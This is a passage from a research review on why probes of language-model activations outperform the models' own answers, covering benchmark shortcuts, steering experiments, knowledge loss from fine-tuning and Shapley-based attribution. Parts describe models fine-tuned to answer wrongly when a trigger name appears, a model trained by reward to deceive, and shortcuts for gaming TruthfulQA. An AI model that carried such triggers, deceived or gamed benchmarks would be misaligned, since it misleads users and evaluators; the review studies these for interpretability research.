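TruthfulQA offers many such shortcuts. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) used two simple rules on the original multiple-choice version. The first eliminates any answer that would make another option true as well, since only one option can be correct. For example, it eliminates "Jesus turned water into wine" because that would make "water can be turned into wine" true too. The second picks the odd one out, because the wrong answers often resemble each other. Together, the rules could in theory find the right answer 79.6% of the time with the questions hidden. A language model applying them got about 67%, compared with 22% for random guessing.

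*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a reply from the benchmark's creators, explains that the original scoring rated each option's probability separately. Models could pick the odd one out once researchers started showing them all the options together, as Park and colleagues do. The creators released a new version with only two options per question, one true and one false.

That removed the odd one out but left other shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model on the answer options alone, and it chose correctly 83% of the time on the two-option version. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reached 68.9% with a logistic regression on six features of the text, including length, hedging and negation. In that dataset, 25% of true answers open with a negation such as "No",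 compared with 6% of false ones.

Language models don't necessarily use such shortcuts when they can see the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 models on 820 commonsense questions chosen to expose shortcut use and found no sign of it. But a probe, unlike these models, trains on the benchmark's labels, and training can greatly improve guessing from the options alone. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark with ten options, fine-tuning raised the options-only accuracy of the model that Chandak and colleagues used from 23% to 41%.

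Shortcuts would also explain why the gap is large on TruthfulQA and absent on MMLU. On MMLU, the classifier given only the options reached 39%, well below the 55% to 79% that Park and colleagues' models scored without help. On TruthfulQA, methods that don't use the question are about as accurate as the knowledge probe (76% to 80%). These numbers come from different versions of the benchmark, so they don't prove that the probe relied on shortcuts. Researchers could test this by training a classifier on the options alone, on the same questions as the probe. They could also train the knowledge probe on the 476 question pairs that *Judging by the Cover* kept after removing those that were easiest to answer by shortcut. On these pairs, the paper's six features have an AUC of only 0.528, where 0.5 is chance.

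BBQ-Age contains a shortcut too, because "undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions. Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time on the two BBQ tests, while the probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. A probe could learn from its labels that this option is often right, much as a fitted threshold would. Always choosing "undetermined" would give about 50% accuracy, but the probe reached 89.1% on BBQ-Age, so it must also have used information about the individual questions.

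### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap between what a probe detects and what the model answers, and much less success in repairing the answers by steering. They gave models 400 short patient descriptions and messages. Doctors had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The chat version of Qwen2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

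The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points, which it gets by subtracting the model's sensitivity (the share of hazards it flags), 45.1%, from the probe's AUC. But sensitivity depends on the model's threshold, while AUC doesn't. The probe's accuracy was 96% and the model's was 70%, a gap of 26 points.

The dataset also made the probe's task easy. Half of the cases were descriptions written by a doctor for the study, and half were real messages from patients. The first group contained 132 of the 144 hazards and only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that recognised the source and flagged everything the doctor wrote would have a sensitivity of 132/144 and would correctly pass 188/256 of the harmless cases. For a yes-or-no classifier, AUC is the average of these two rates:

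AUC = (132/144 + 188/256) / 2 ≈ 0.83

The probe did better than this, but its AUC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the activations still mostly reflect individual words. It may have needed little more than vocabulary and writing style. Measuring the AUC separately within each source would remove this advantage.

Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of turning missed hazards into detections. The first used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which researchers can switch up or down. The other three used Qwen. One changed features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The remaining two added the average difference between detected and missed hazards to the activations, at layer 22 or 23. (The paper calls the layer 22 version activation patching, though it adds a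 direction instead of copying an activation.)

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Random control: corrected, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
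| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not completed |

Changing named concepts did no better than changing random ones. Changing the autoencoder features had no effect, even though 3,695 of them were statistically associated with hazards. The paper suggests that later layers compensated for the change. But the researchers trained the autoencoder on only these 400 cases, and changing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak to alter any answer.

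The direction at layer 23 gave the best result, a net gain of 15 detections. At strength 5, it gained 10 while a random direction lost 6, so the effect at high strength probably isn't due to random disturbance. However, the counts cover only hazards. If steering made the model more likely to flag any message, it would also flag more harmless ones, and the gain would only reflect a lower threshold for flagging.

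The grading was also a problem. The researchers counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained phrases such as "call your doctor", but the model often worded this advice differently, for example by telling the patient to contact their healthcare provider. A better list of phrases raised Qwen's measured sensitivity before any steering from 45.1% to 72.9% and reduced the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39. About half of the errors that steering was supposed to repair were therefore probably grading errors. In some of the answers counted as corrected, steering may also have changed only the wording.

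Basu and colleagues found that these four interventions corrected few of the errors they counted. That result is too narrow to support their conclusion that current methods can't reliably turn near-perfect internal knowledge into correct answers. They also never steered along the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases. The direction they used at layer 23 had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with that one.

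### Failed steering on questions the model can answer

Failed steering also doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Ming Liu (2026) had the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answer medical exam questions ten times each, writing out its reasoning. Liu then studied wrong answers to questions that the model got right in at least six of the ten attempts. The model can evidently answer these questions, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors.

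A probe distinguished these errors from correct answers with up to 81.5% accuracy. Liu tried 29 variants of fixed steering on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, layer and strength. None reliably improved the model's accuracy. Steering along the direction for this type of error changed it by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4), and steering along the general direction from wrong to right answers lowered it by 12.1 points. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers, without any steering, raised it by 7.4 points.

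The interventions changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the three variants that Liu examined in detail. The same code also steered the model towards refusing requests, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the result. Nine variants on Qwen2.5 7B and a smaller test on science questions gave similar results.

Liu's explanation is that the direction overlaps with computation the model needs to answer. About 88% of the direction for these errors coincides with the general direction between right and wrong answers. Removing it from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average.

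Timing may also matter, because Liu computed most of the directions from finished answers but applied them while the model was still writing. Probes separated these errors from others with 54.4% accuracy at the end of the prompt and 62.3% at the end of the finished answer, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the signal therefore seems to develop during the reasoning. A probe might detect that an argument has gone wrong without containing anything that would have prevented the mistake.

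Liu did slightly better with a more flexible method, training a small non-linear network to adjust each activation. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, so not every kind of steering fails as fixed directions did.

Steering has a more basic problem when the model must recall a fact, because a direction that represents "true" doesn't contain the missing name or date. Adding the direction might help if the correct answer was already a close second, but it can't supply an answer that the later layers failed to retrieve, even if the model has stored that answer.

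### Controls for steering experiments

These studies suggest several checks that researchers need before they can interpret a steering result:

- Random directions of the same size. Any disturbance will flip some borderline answers, and a few of them will become correct.
- Correct answers broken. Liu's non-linear network corrected 140 answers and broke 104, which a net gain of 2.8 points conceals. For yes-or-no tasks, the count should cover both classes, including false alarms.
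- Several strengths. An effect may appear only when the push is strong. In Li and colleagues' tests, the score rose with strength and then fell again.
- Other datasets. Most of Park and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between benchmarks. When they applied probes from the mathematics problems to a set of algorithmic puzzles, steering corrected few answers and broke many more.
- A behaviour that steering is known to change, such as refusal. If steering fails there too, the method or the code is probably at fault.
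- Choices from a source without the model's knowledge. Researchers could feed Park and colleagues' formula the choices of a classifier that sees only the answer options. If accuracy rose as much as with the knowledge probe, the repair would be no evidence of hidden knowledge.

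## Training models in which the cause is known

In most of the experiments so far, researchers study a finished model to find out what is wrong with it. Several explanations often fit the results, and there is no known answer to check them against. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have one particular fault. If they also train a second model that differs only in lacking that fault, they can attribute any difference in results to it.

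These models are less realistic than ones trained in the ordinary way. They are usually small, the facts in them are often invented, and a fault added by brief fine-tuning may be easier to detect than one that develops during ordinary training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines models deliberately given a flaw, and reports that measures of their realism correlate with the results of auditing them. It recommends adding the flaw through preference training instead of example answers, then moving the weights part of the way back towards the base model. It also warns that optimising too hard for these measures could still produce an unrealistic model.

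### Facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences. Each kind of sentence had about 50 templates. Apart from the place of work, which followed from the employer, the details were random, so a model couldn't guess one from another.

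They trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The models could answer the test questions only by using what they had learned from the biographies.

| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One, sentences always in the same order | 9.7 |
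| One, sentences in random order | 4.4 |
| Same sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, same order | 41 |
| Five wordings, random order | 96.6 |

Models trained on one biography per person memorised the text. Given the preceding text of a biography, they predicted the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy, but they could answer few questions about the person. They did best on birth dates (33%), which always came first after the name. A model with 682 million parameters that had seen each person 1,350 times did no better.

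Other changes to the training also helped, even though the people tested still had only one biography each. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the pre-training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%. In another experiment, adding 100,000 more people with five varied biographies each raised accuracy on the original people from 4.4% to 86.8%. Whether a model can recall a fact therefore depends partly on how it learned other facts.

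### What the probes found at the name

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the last layer at the points in a biography just before each detail. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the probe for the employer was about 2% accurate until the token directly before the employer, where it became almost perfect. When the model had been trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probes for all six details were close to 100% accurate from the first of these points. They also trained probes on the model when its input was only a person's name, and the accuracy of these probes closely followed the model's accuracy on questions.

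When biographies always give their facts in the same order, a model can learn to predict the employer from everything before it, including the birth date and university, so it never has to link the employer to the name alone. Shuffling the facts puts the employer first in some biographies, so the model has to learn that link.

This is good evidence that a fact can be encoded but not recalled. A model trained on single biographies would probably pass the encoding tests that Calderon and colleagues used, because those tests supply the text that precedes the answer. It would fail a plain question, and here we know the training text is the cause.

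But this failure doesn't produce a probe-generation gap, because the probe at the name fails along with the output. It matches the strict form of prompt-dependent recall, in which the prompt never brings the fact into the activations. It can't explain cases in which a probe finds the answer on the same prompt that the model gets wrong. (A probe that reads a candidate answer, like the one in *Inside-Out*, might do better, but Allen-Zhu and Li didn't try one.)

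The result also suggests one way written reasoning could help. A model that recited the biography before answering would supply the missing context itself, which rewording the question wouldn't do.

Facts about well-known people appear online in many wordings, so training on a single biography per person represents, at best, how models learn rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results in later work that used models with 1 billion parameters and data on 20 million people, which is still far from the scale and variety of ordinary pre-training.

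### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, the models had to judge sums such as 23 + 41 = 64. With "Bob" in the prompt, they learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, as in 23 + 41 = 74.

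The researchers then trained probes on prompts with "Alice" and tested them on prompts with "Bob". In the training prompts, the model's output matched the right answer, so a probe could have learned to predict either. On the "Bob" prompts, probes in the middle layers usually predicted the right answer, while those in later layers sometimes predicted the output.

They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

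share recovered = (AUC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUC of a last-layer probe trained on the right answers in "Alice" prompts. The floor is the AUC of a last-layer probe trained on the wrong answers in "Bob" prompts but scored against the right answers. On average, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. When the test questions were harder than the training questions, the best probe recovered about three-quarters of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

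The last layer also still contained the right answer. A probe trained on correct labels in the "Bob" prompts had an AUC of 0.862 on that layer, compared with 0.867 in the "Alice" prompts. The models therefore produced wrong answers without erasing the right ones, as we would expect if one signal outweighs another.

These models show what an output override looks like, but not that ordinary models have one. Mallen and colleagues rewarded their models for giving a wrong answer whenever a certain name appeared, but nobody trained Gemma to name the wrong manufacturer of a bus. A probe can find the right answer in a model that has an override, but a probe being more accurate than the output doesn't show that the model has one.

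Mallen and colleagues also trained in a behaviour without specifying the mechanism that produces it. They adjusted weights throughout the network and didn't test which components switched the answer, so these models can't be used to check whether the logit lens or ablation would find the right layer.

The evidence is also uneven for factual recall. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. There was almost no gap to recover on the capitals and authors datasets because the models barely learned the errors.

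How the researchers planted the fault also affected the results. Most of the models received only small, low-rank changes to their weights. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead, the share that the best method recovered fell from 76% to 69%. A diagnostic may look more reliable than it is if researchers test it only on lightly modified models.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines the same ambiguity in a model that learned through rewards to deceive. In contexts where the model deceives, its output is the exact opposite of the right answer. A probe trained only on contexts where the model answers truthfully could be tracking either the right answer or the output, so its failure in deceptive contexts doesn't prove that the right answer is missing. Training the probe on both kinds of context removes the ambiguity.

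### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Post-training could cause errors by teaching a model facts it didn't already know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on a base model, PaLM 2-S, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first asked it each question with ten different sets of solved examples and sorted the facts by how often the model answered correctly. A fact counted as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even in repeated sampling.

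They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal amounts of data with different shares of unknown facts. The table gives accuracy in percent on test questions that weren't in the training data.

| Test facts, by answers before fine-tuning | Trained on unknown facts, stopped early | Trained on unknown facts until learned | Trained on well-known facts until learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer always right | 95.6 | 55.8 | 98.4 |
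| Greedy answer sometimes right | 52.9 | 36.6 | 58.8 |
| Only sampled answers ever right | 6.5 | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| Never right | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

The model learned unknown facts slowly, and training on them did most of its damage after the model had learned them. Long training on well-known facts did almost no damage, so the number of training steps can't explain the damage from unknown facts.

Accuracy also fell on kinds of facts that weren't in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues think this shows that the model had learned to give answers that weren't based on what it knew. In a test where the model didn't know half of the training facts, they replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". The model's accuracy on the questions it still answered then stayed at 61.8% however long the training lasted. With the original answers, overall accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% as training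 continued.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a later study, points to another cause. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model learned both sets perfectly. With a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on the realistic names, but by at most 4 points after training on the identifiers.

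If the model had only learned to guess, or had run out of space, both sets should have done similar damage. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar representations. They also tested names of intermediate similarity. With 10,000 facts, the losses rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more like real city names. These results don't completely rule out learned guessing, because a model could learn to guess only about things that look like place names.

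### Lost or harder to elicit?

Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, tested whether better prompts could recover the accuracy lost by training on unknown facts. On a set of simple factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 28.3% of the time after training on unknown facts and 40.3% after training on known ones. When the prompt included solved examples with short reasoning, the scores were 41.6% and 43.5%, which reduced the difference from 12 points to about 2.

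The solved examples didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so many of the facts must have been harder to elicit rather than lost. But Gong and colleagues tried three sets of examples and reported the one that worked best for the model trained on unknown facts, which makes the remaining gap look smaller. Just rewording the questions didn't close the gap. On MMLU exam questions, the prompts widened it from about 3 points to 13, though both models improved.

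Their most dramatic result is less informative. They made facts "unknown" to a 70-billion-parameter model by inserting special characters into the names. After training on these altered questions, the model answered 44.7% correctly, or 84.1% when the prompt told it to ignore the characters. But it already knew these facts under their normal names, so the result shows that a prompt can help a model recognize altered names, not that it can restore a damaged memory.

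The interference account also suggests that an old fact can survive. It treats the model as a memory that adds up links between subjects and answers. Learning a new fact changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject by

change = η × u_y · (u_new − ū) × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate, u_y and u_new are the unembedding rows for *y* and the new answer, and ū is the average row weighted by the model's prediction. The vectors k_new and k_old represent the two subjects. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score for "Greece" also rises for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. Milan's link to Italy is still there, but "Greece" may now outscore it.

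If this is right, "Italy" should often remain a close second, and a probe might still find it. The researchers acknowledge that interference may damage recall without erasing knowledge, but neither they nor Gong and colleagues trained a probe to test this.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the problem by matching the training answers to what the base model already knew. For each claim in an answer, they asked Qwen3-4B five questions, sampled two replies to each, and removed the claim if the model couldn't recall it consistently. In a controlled test, they varied only the share of known facts in the training answers. The table shows the results for biographies of 500 people.

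| Known facts in training answers (%) | Factuality score (%) | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.9 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 |
| 50 | 38.7 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 |
| 0 | 38.4 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 |

The factuality score counts a refusal as fully correct. Without the refusals, the best model's score would be about 47%, compared with 38% for the worst. The best model also produced the fewest supported claims. As Becker and colleagues acknowledge, it was more cautious, and there is no sign that it recovered facts the other models had lost.

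So at least on simple questions, much of the knowledge a model seems to lose after training on facts it didn't know is still in the model, but the model can't access it. None of these studies probed the models' activations for the missing answers, so it is unknown whether the rest is gone.

### Testing the diagnostics on planted faults

No published study appears to have planted several of the proposed causes in otherwise identical models and checked whether the usual diagnostics could tell them apart. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies would be a good starting point. Researchers could train a 12-layer model on five varied biographies per person and teach it to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether Anya Briar Forger studied at MIT. Half of the questions would name the wrong university. Once the model answered nearly all of them correctly, they could make three faulty versions:

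- Threshold fault: add a constant to the YES logit that is large enough to make the model always answer YES.
- Override: find the layer by which a probe can read the right verdict, freeze the model up to there, and train the remaining layers to answer by an irrelevant rule, such as whether the person's name starts with a letter from A to M.
- Never taught: repeat the original training, but leave out the universities of the people in the test.

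All three would get about half of the answers right, so accuracy alone couldn't distinguish them. The diagnostics should give different results:

| Measurement | Threshold fault | Override | Never taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the logit margin | High | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| AUC of a middle-layer probe | High | High | About 0.5 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | High | About 50% | About 50% |
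| Effect of switching off late components | Still mostly YES | Some right answers return | No improvement |

The first three rows follow the approach of *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, which diagnoses faults by comparing a probe with the logit margin. Those rows can't distinguish an override from a misaligned output, so it would be useful to add a fourth model whose unembedding rows for YES and NO are replaced with random ones. This would leave the verdict in the last layer but make the margin useless. Switching off late components shouldn't repair that model.

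The override has to follow an irrelevant rule because swapping the answers would fix a model that simply reversed every verdict.

The never-taught model would also show whether a probe can appear to find knowledge that the model lacks. The universities are random, so a probe with an AUC clearly above 0.5 must be using a flaw in the test. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues designed the probe's training data to keep the probe from merely detecting whether the model knows an answer, but they didn't test whether other training data would have caused this problem. Researchers could test this with a model that had learned the universities of only half of the test people. They would train a probe on each kind of data and measure how well each probe ranked answers about the other half.

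The people who run the diagnostics shouldn't know which model has which fault. They should also test weaker versions of the faults, such as a smaller constant or an override that affects only one person in ten, to find out how large a fault must be for the methods to detect it. If the methods work on these models, the next step would be to plant the same faults in a model trained on ordinary text and test it on real facts.

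## Dividing the gap among several causes

Most of the experiments so far test whether a model has a particular fault. A model can have several faults, so researchers also need to know how much each one contributes to the gap. To find out, they usually repair a fault and measure how much accuracy improves.

### Repairing one fault after another

Successive repair starts from the model's own answers, adds one repair at a time, and credits each with the resulting gain in accuracy. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* gives the figures for Qwen3-0.6B on a logic task, where the model answered YES to every question.

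| Stage | Accuracy | Gain | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 0.500 | | |
| Fitted threshold | 0.810 | 0.310 | 78% |
| Probe | 0.898 | 0.088 | 22% |

By this measure, the misplaced threshold accounts for 78% of the gap. The remaining 22% is not assigned to a specific cause. The probe read an earlier layer than the output does, along a direction fitted to labelled examples, and either difference could have helped it. The probe's score is also not an upper limit, since the model reached 0.902 when it reasoned in writing.

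The split also depends on repairing the threshold first. Suppose the researchers had first replaced the model's output direction with the probe's and left the average margin 4.6 standard deviations above the cutoff. The model would still have answered YES almost every time, so accuracy would have stayed near 0.500. Fitting the threshold afterwards would have added the full 0.398, and the entire gain would have been attributed to the threshold.

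Repairs can also overlap. Four solved examples in the prompt raised the same model's accuracy to 0.819, closing 80% of the gap, mostly by moving the threshold. The fitted threshold closed 78%, so adding the two shares would account for 158% of the gap. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) describes an extreme case in finance, in which two features can each produce the whole result, so whichever is counted first gets all the credit.

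Yan and colleagues' results show a similar overlap. On logic problems with three possible answers, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy was 33.3% when they scored each answer by the probability of its full text, while a probe's was 83.0%. Adding a constant to each answer's score raised the model's accuracy to 60.2%, closing 54% of the gap. Comparing only the logits of the answer labels instead raised it to 57.4%, closing 48%. The two shares add up to 102%, so the repairs must overlap unless applying both would make the model more accurate than the probe.

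A cause's share of the gap means little when the gap is small. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 0.932 for written replies, 0.927 with a fitted threshold and 0.950 for the probe. The gap between written replies and the probe is only 0.018, and the threshold's share of it is −28%.

### Two repairs that help each other

Suppose that repair A adds 10 percentage points by itself, repair B adds 6, and the two together add 22. The interaction is the part of the joint gain that the separate gains don't explain:

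interaction = 22 − 10 − 6 = 6 points

Successive repair gives these 6 points to whichever repair comes second.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 12 |
| B, then A | 16 | 6 |
| Average | 13 | 9 |

B looks slightly more important in the first order, and A looks much more important in the other. The averages in the last row are the Shapley shares. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) defines a Shapley share as the average contribution over all possible orders, an idea that comes from the theory of cooperative games. With *n* repairs, the share of repair *i* is

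φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of repairs that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of repairs in it, and v(S) is the gain from making all of them.

In *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, Jansma (2026) proves that averaging over orders is equivalent to splitting each interaction equally among the factors involved. A gets its own 10 points plus half of the 6-point interaction, and B gets its own 6 points plus the other half. The shares always add up to the total gain, and a repair that never changes anything gets zero. Economists face the same problem when they divide a result among several inputs, and Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend a closely related method in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*.

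The 6 points appear only when both repairs are in place. The Shapley method splits them equally as a rule of fairness, so a Shapley share doesn't describe a mechanism, and no experiment could show that 3 of the points belong to A. A's share of 13 points doesn't predict the effect of repair A, which adds 10 points alone and 16 when the other repair is already in place. The share can also change when researchers add a third repair to the list, even though the model hasn't changed.

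If repairing the output direction in Qwen3-0.6B added nothing alone and 8.8 points after the threshold repair, the Shapley shares would be 35.4 points for the threshold and 4.4 for the direction, or 89% and 11%. Both this split and the original 78% and 22% are valid, but they measure different things about the same model.

### Testing every combination

A factorial experiment tests every combination of repairs, which takes 2ⁿ conditions for *n* repairs. It measures interactions between repairs directly, so readers can see which gains require two repairs at once before anyone divides the gap among causes.

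Interactions can be large in other complex systems. Jansma tested 14 influences on warming in 16,384 runs of a simple climate model. The influences' individual effects added up to only 77% of their joint effect on a measure of warming above 2°C, and interactions accounted for the other 23%.

If that many runs are impractical, researchers can sample random orders of the repairs and estimate only the Shapley shares. According to Jansma, sampling M orders of n repairs requires at most 2 + M(n − 1) conditions. With ten repairs, 20 orders would require at most 182 conditions instead of 1,024, but they wouldn't recover every interaction.

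A factorial design assumes that researchers can switch each repair on and off independently, and that each repair means the same thing in every condition. But a threshold fitted to one wording may work badly for another, so researchers have to define that repair as fitting a new threshold in each condition.

### Measuring what passes through an activation

Mediation analysis asks how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose one prompt works and another fails, and let Y(p, a) be the logit margin when the model receives prompt *p* but researchers set one of its activations to *a*. Then

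total effect = Y(working, a from working) − Y(failing, a from failing)

indirect effect = Y(failing, a from working) − Y(failing, a from failing)

direct effect = Y(working, a from failing) − Y(failing, a from failing)

Activation patching measures the indirect effect. The direct effect is the change that remains when the model gets the working prompt but the activation comes from the failing run. The two effects needn't add up to the total effect, because they can interact, just as repairs can.

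In studies of people, analysts have to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the intermediate step and the outcome. Researchers who set a model's activations themselves don't need that assumption, but they still have to assume that the model behaves normally with an activation taken from another run, and that the activation reflects only the cause they want to measure. For example, if the intermediate step is the final logit margin of a forced choice, the indirect effect is 100% whatever went wrong earlier.

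Ding and Zhang (2026) show in *Causal Tongue-Tie* how much the choice of intervention matters. They asked eight models about cause and effect in prompts that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own answers were right 35% to 53% of the time.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found a direction that separates a question from its reversed version. On 30 pairs of commonsense questions, removing this direction shrank the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two versions by 96%. But the direction had almost no effect in another test, where changing the activation's position along it moved accuracy on the contradictory prompts by at most 2.5 points.

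Copying the whole layer-27 activation from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. The model has only 28 layers, so some corrections may have come from copying over the other question's YES or NO answer.

### Sorting questions by what repairs them

Researchers can also try each repair on every question and count how many it fixes. Sok and colleagues report enough data to do this for two repairs on Llama-3.1 8B. The first gave the model the first token of the correct answer. The second sampled 16 answers with written reasoning and counted as a success if any answer was right. The second repair corrected 59% of all errors, including 77% of those that the first corrected. The table gives approximate percentages of errors, calculated from their figures.

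| | Reasoning recovers it | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **First token corrects it** | 36 | 11 |
| **First token doesn't** | 23 | 30 |

One intervention fixes 46% of the errors and the other fixes 59%, which adds up to more than 100%, yet 30% of the errors are fixed by neither. If the interventions worked independently, about 27% of the errors would be fixed by both, but the table shows 36%. This could mean that they repair the same fault, or just that some questions are easier and respond to any help. Both interventions also use the correct answer, one as a clue and the other to pick out a success.

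Sorting explains where an interaction comes from. If repairs never spoil a right answer, then

interaction = questions that need both repairs − questions that either repair fixes

The example with gains of 10, 6 and 22 points could therefore describe very different sets of 100 questions:

| Questions fixed by | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 6 |
| B only | 6 | 2 |
| Either A or B | 0 | 4 |
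| Only A and B together | 6 | 10 |

In a factorial experiment, average accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two sets. The interaction can also be zero even when many questions need both repairs, if the same number can be fixed by either repair alone.

Sorting works only if corrections are real and repeatable. Some answers change by chance, so each question needs several samples or wordings. Repairs also spoil some right answers. The constants that Yan and colleagues added for Qwen3.5-9B corrected 371 of 1,000 answers and spoiled 102, for a net gain of 269. Before the repair, the model answered "unknown" to 999 of the 1,000 problems, so "unknown" must have been the correct answer to nearly all the problems it got wrong only after the repair.

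### Why the scale changes the shares

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

log-odds = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

In log-odds, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracies of 0.500, 0.810 and 0.898 become 0, 1.45 and 2.18. The threshold's share of the gap falls from 78% to 67% because log-odds give more weight to gains near 100%. On AUC, the same model scores 0.5 from its answers, 0.887 from its margin and 0.964 from the probe, so the margin closes 83% of the gap.

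The scale used to measure the effects of two repairs can create an interaction between them. Suppose accuracy starts at 5% and each repair adds exactly 1 to the log-odds, with or without the other, so the interaction is zero on the log-odds scale. Either repair alone raises accuracy by about 7.5 points, but together they raise it by 23, so 8 points seem to need both repairs when the effects are measured in accuracy.

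Accuracy is the natural scale for measuring how many more answers the model would get right after a repair. Log-odds make more sense if the repairs change the model's scores independently. Reporting both lets readers check whether a study's conclusion depends on the scale.

### When an average mixes different faults

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested whether models can identify who is meant to act in sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is meant to leave in the first sentence and John in the second, so picking the noun nearest to "leave" gives the right answer only for "told".

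When Qwen3-14B had to choose the correct paraphrase, it was right on 95.8% of "told" sentences and 58.3% of "promised" sentences. Probes reached 100% on both. The gap averages 23 points, but it is 4 points for "told" sentences and 42 for "promised" sentences. A preference for the nearest noun could explain this difference, but a researcher who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect it.

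There were only 24 sentences of each type, in three languages, and the probe score is the best over many layers and combinations of words, which inflates it. Still, the difference is one error against ten, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

Lu and colleagues also checked five other explanations, including option order, loss of information in late layers and the format of the prompt. They conclude that none explains the gap. But they tested whether the gap remained in each check, not how much it shrank, so they could have rejected an explanation that accounted for a quarter of it.

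### Has anyone divided the gap?

No published study appears to have divided the probe-generation gap among more than two causes. The closest results are Villuri and colleagues' figures, which separate the effect of the threshold from everything else, and Yan and colleagues' figures. The latter separate what is lost between the hidden state and the label logits from what is lost when the model scores the full text of an answer. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failed recall and the rest to missing facts, but they sort facts by the model's answers and don't use a probe.

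Chen and colleagues studied a different gap, between judging words and listing them, and divided it by adding a middle condition in which the model labelled all 15 words in one reply. Comparing this condition with judging words separately measures how much performance drops when the model handles the words together, and comparing it with free listing measures how much further it drops when the model has to produce a list.

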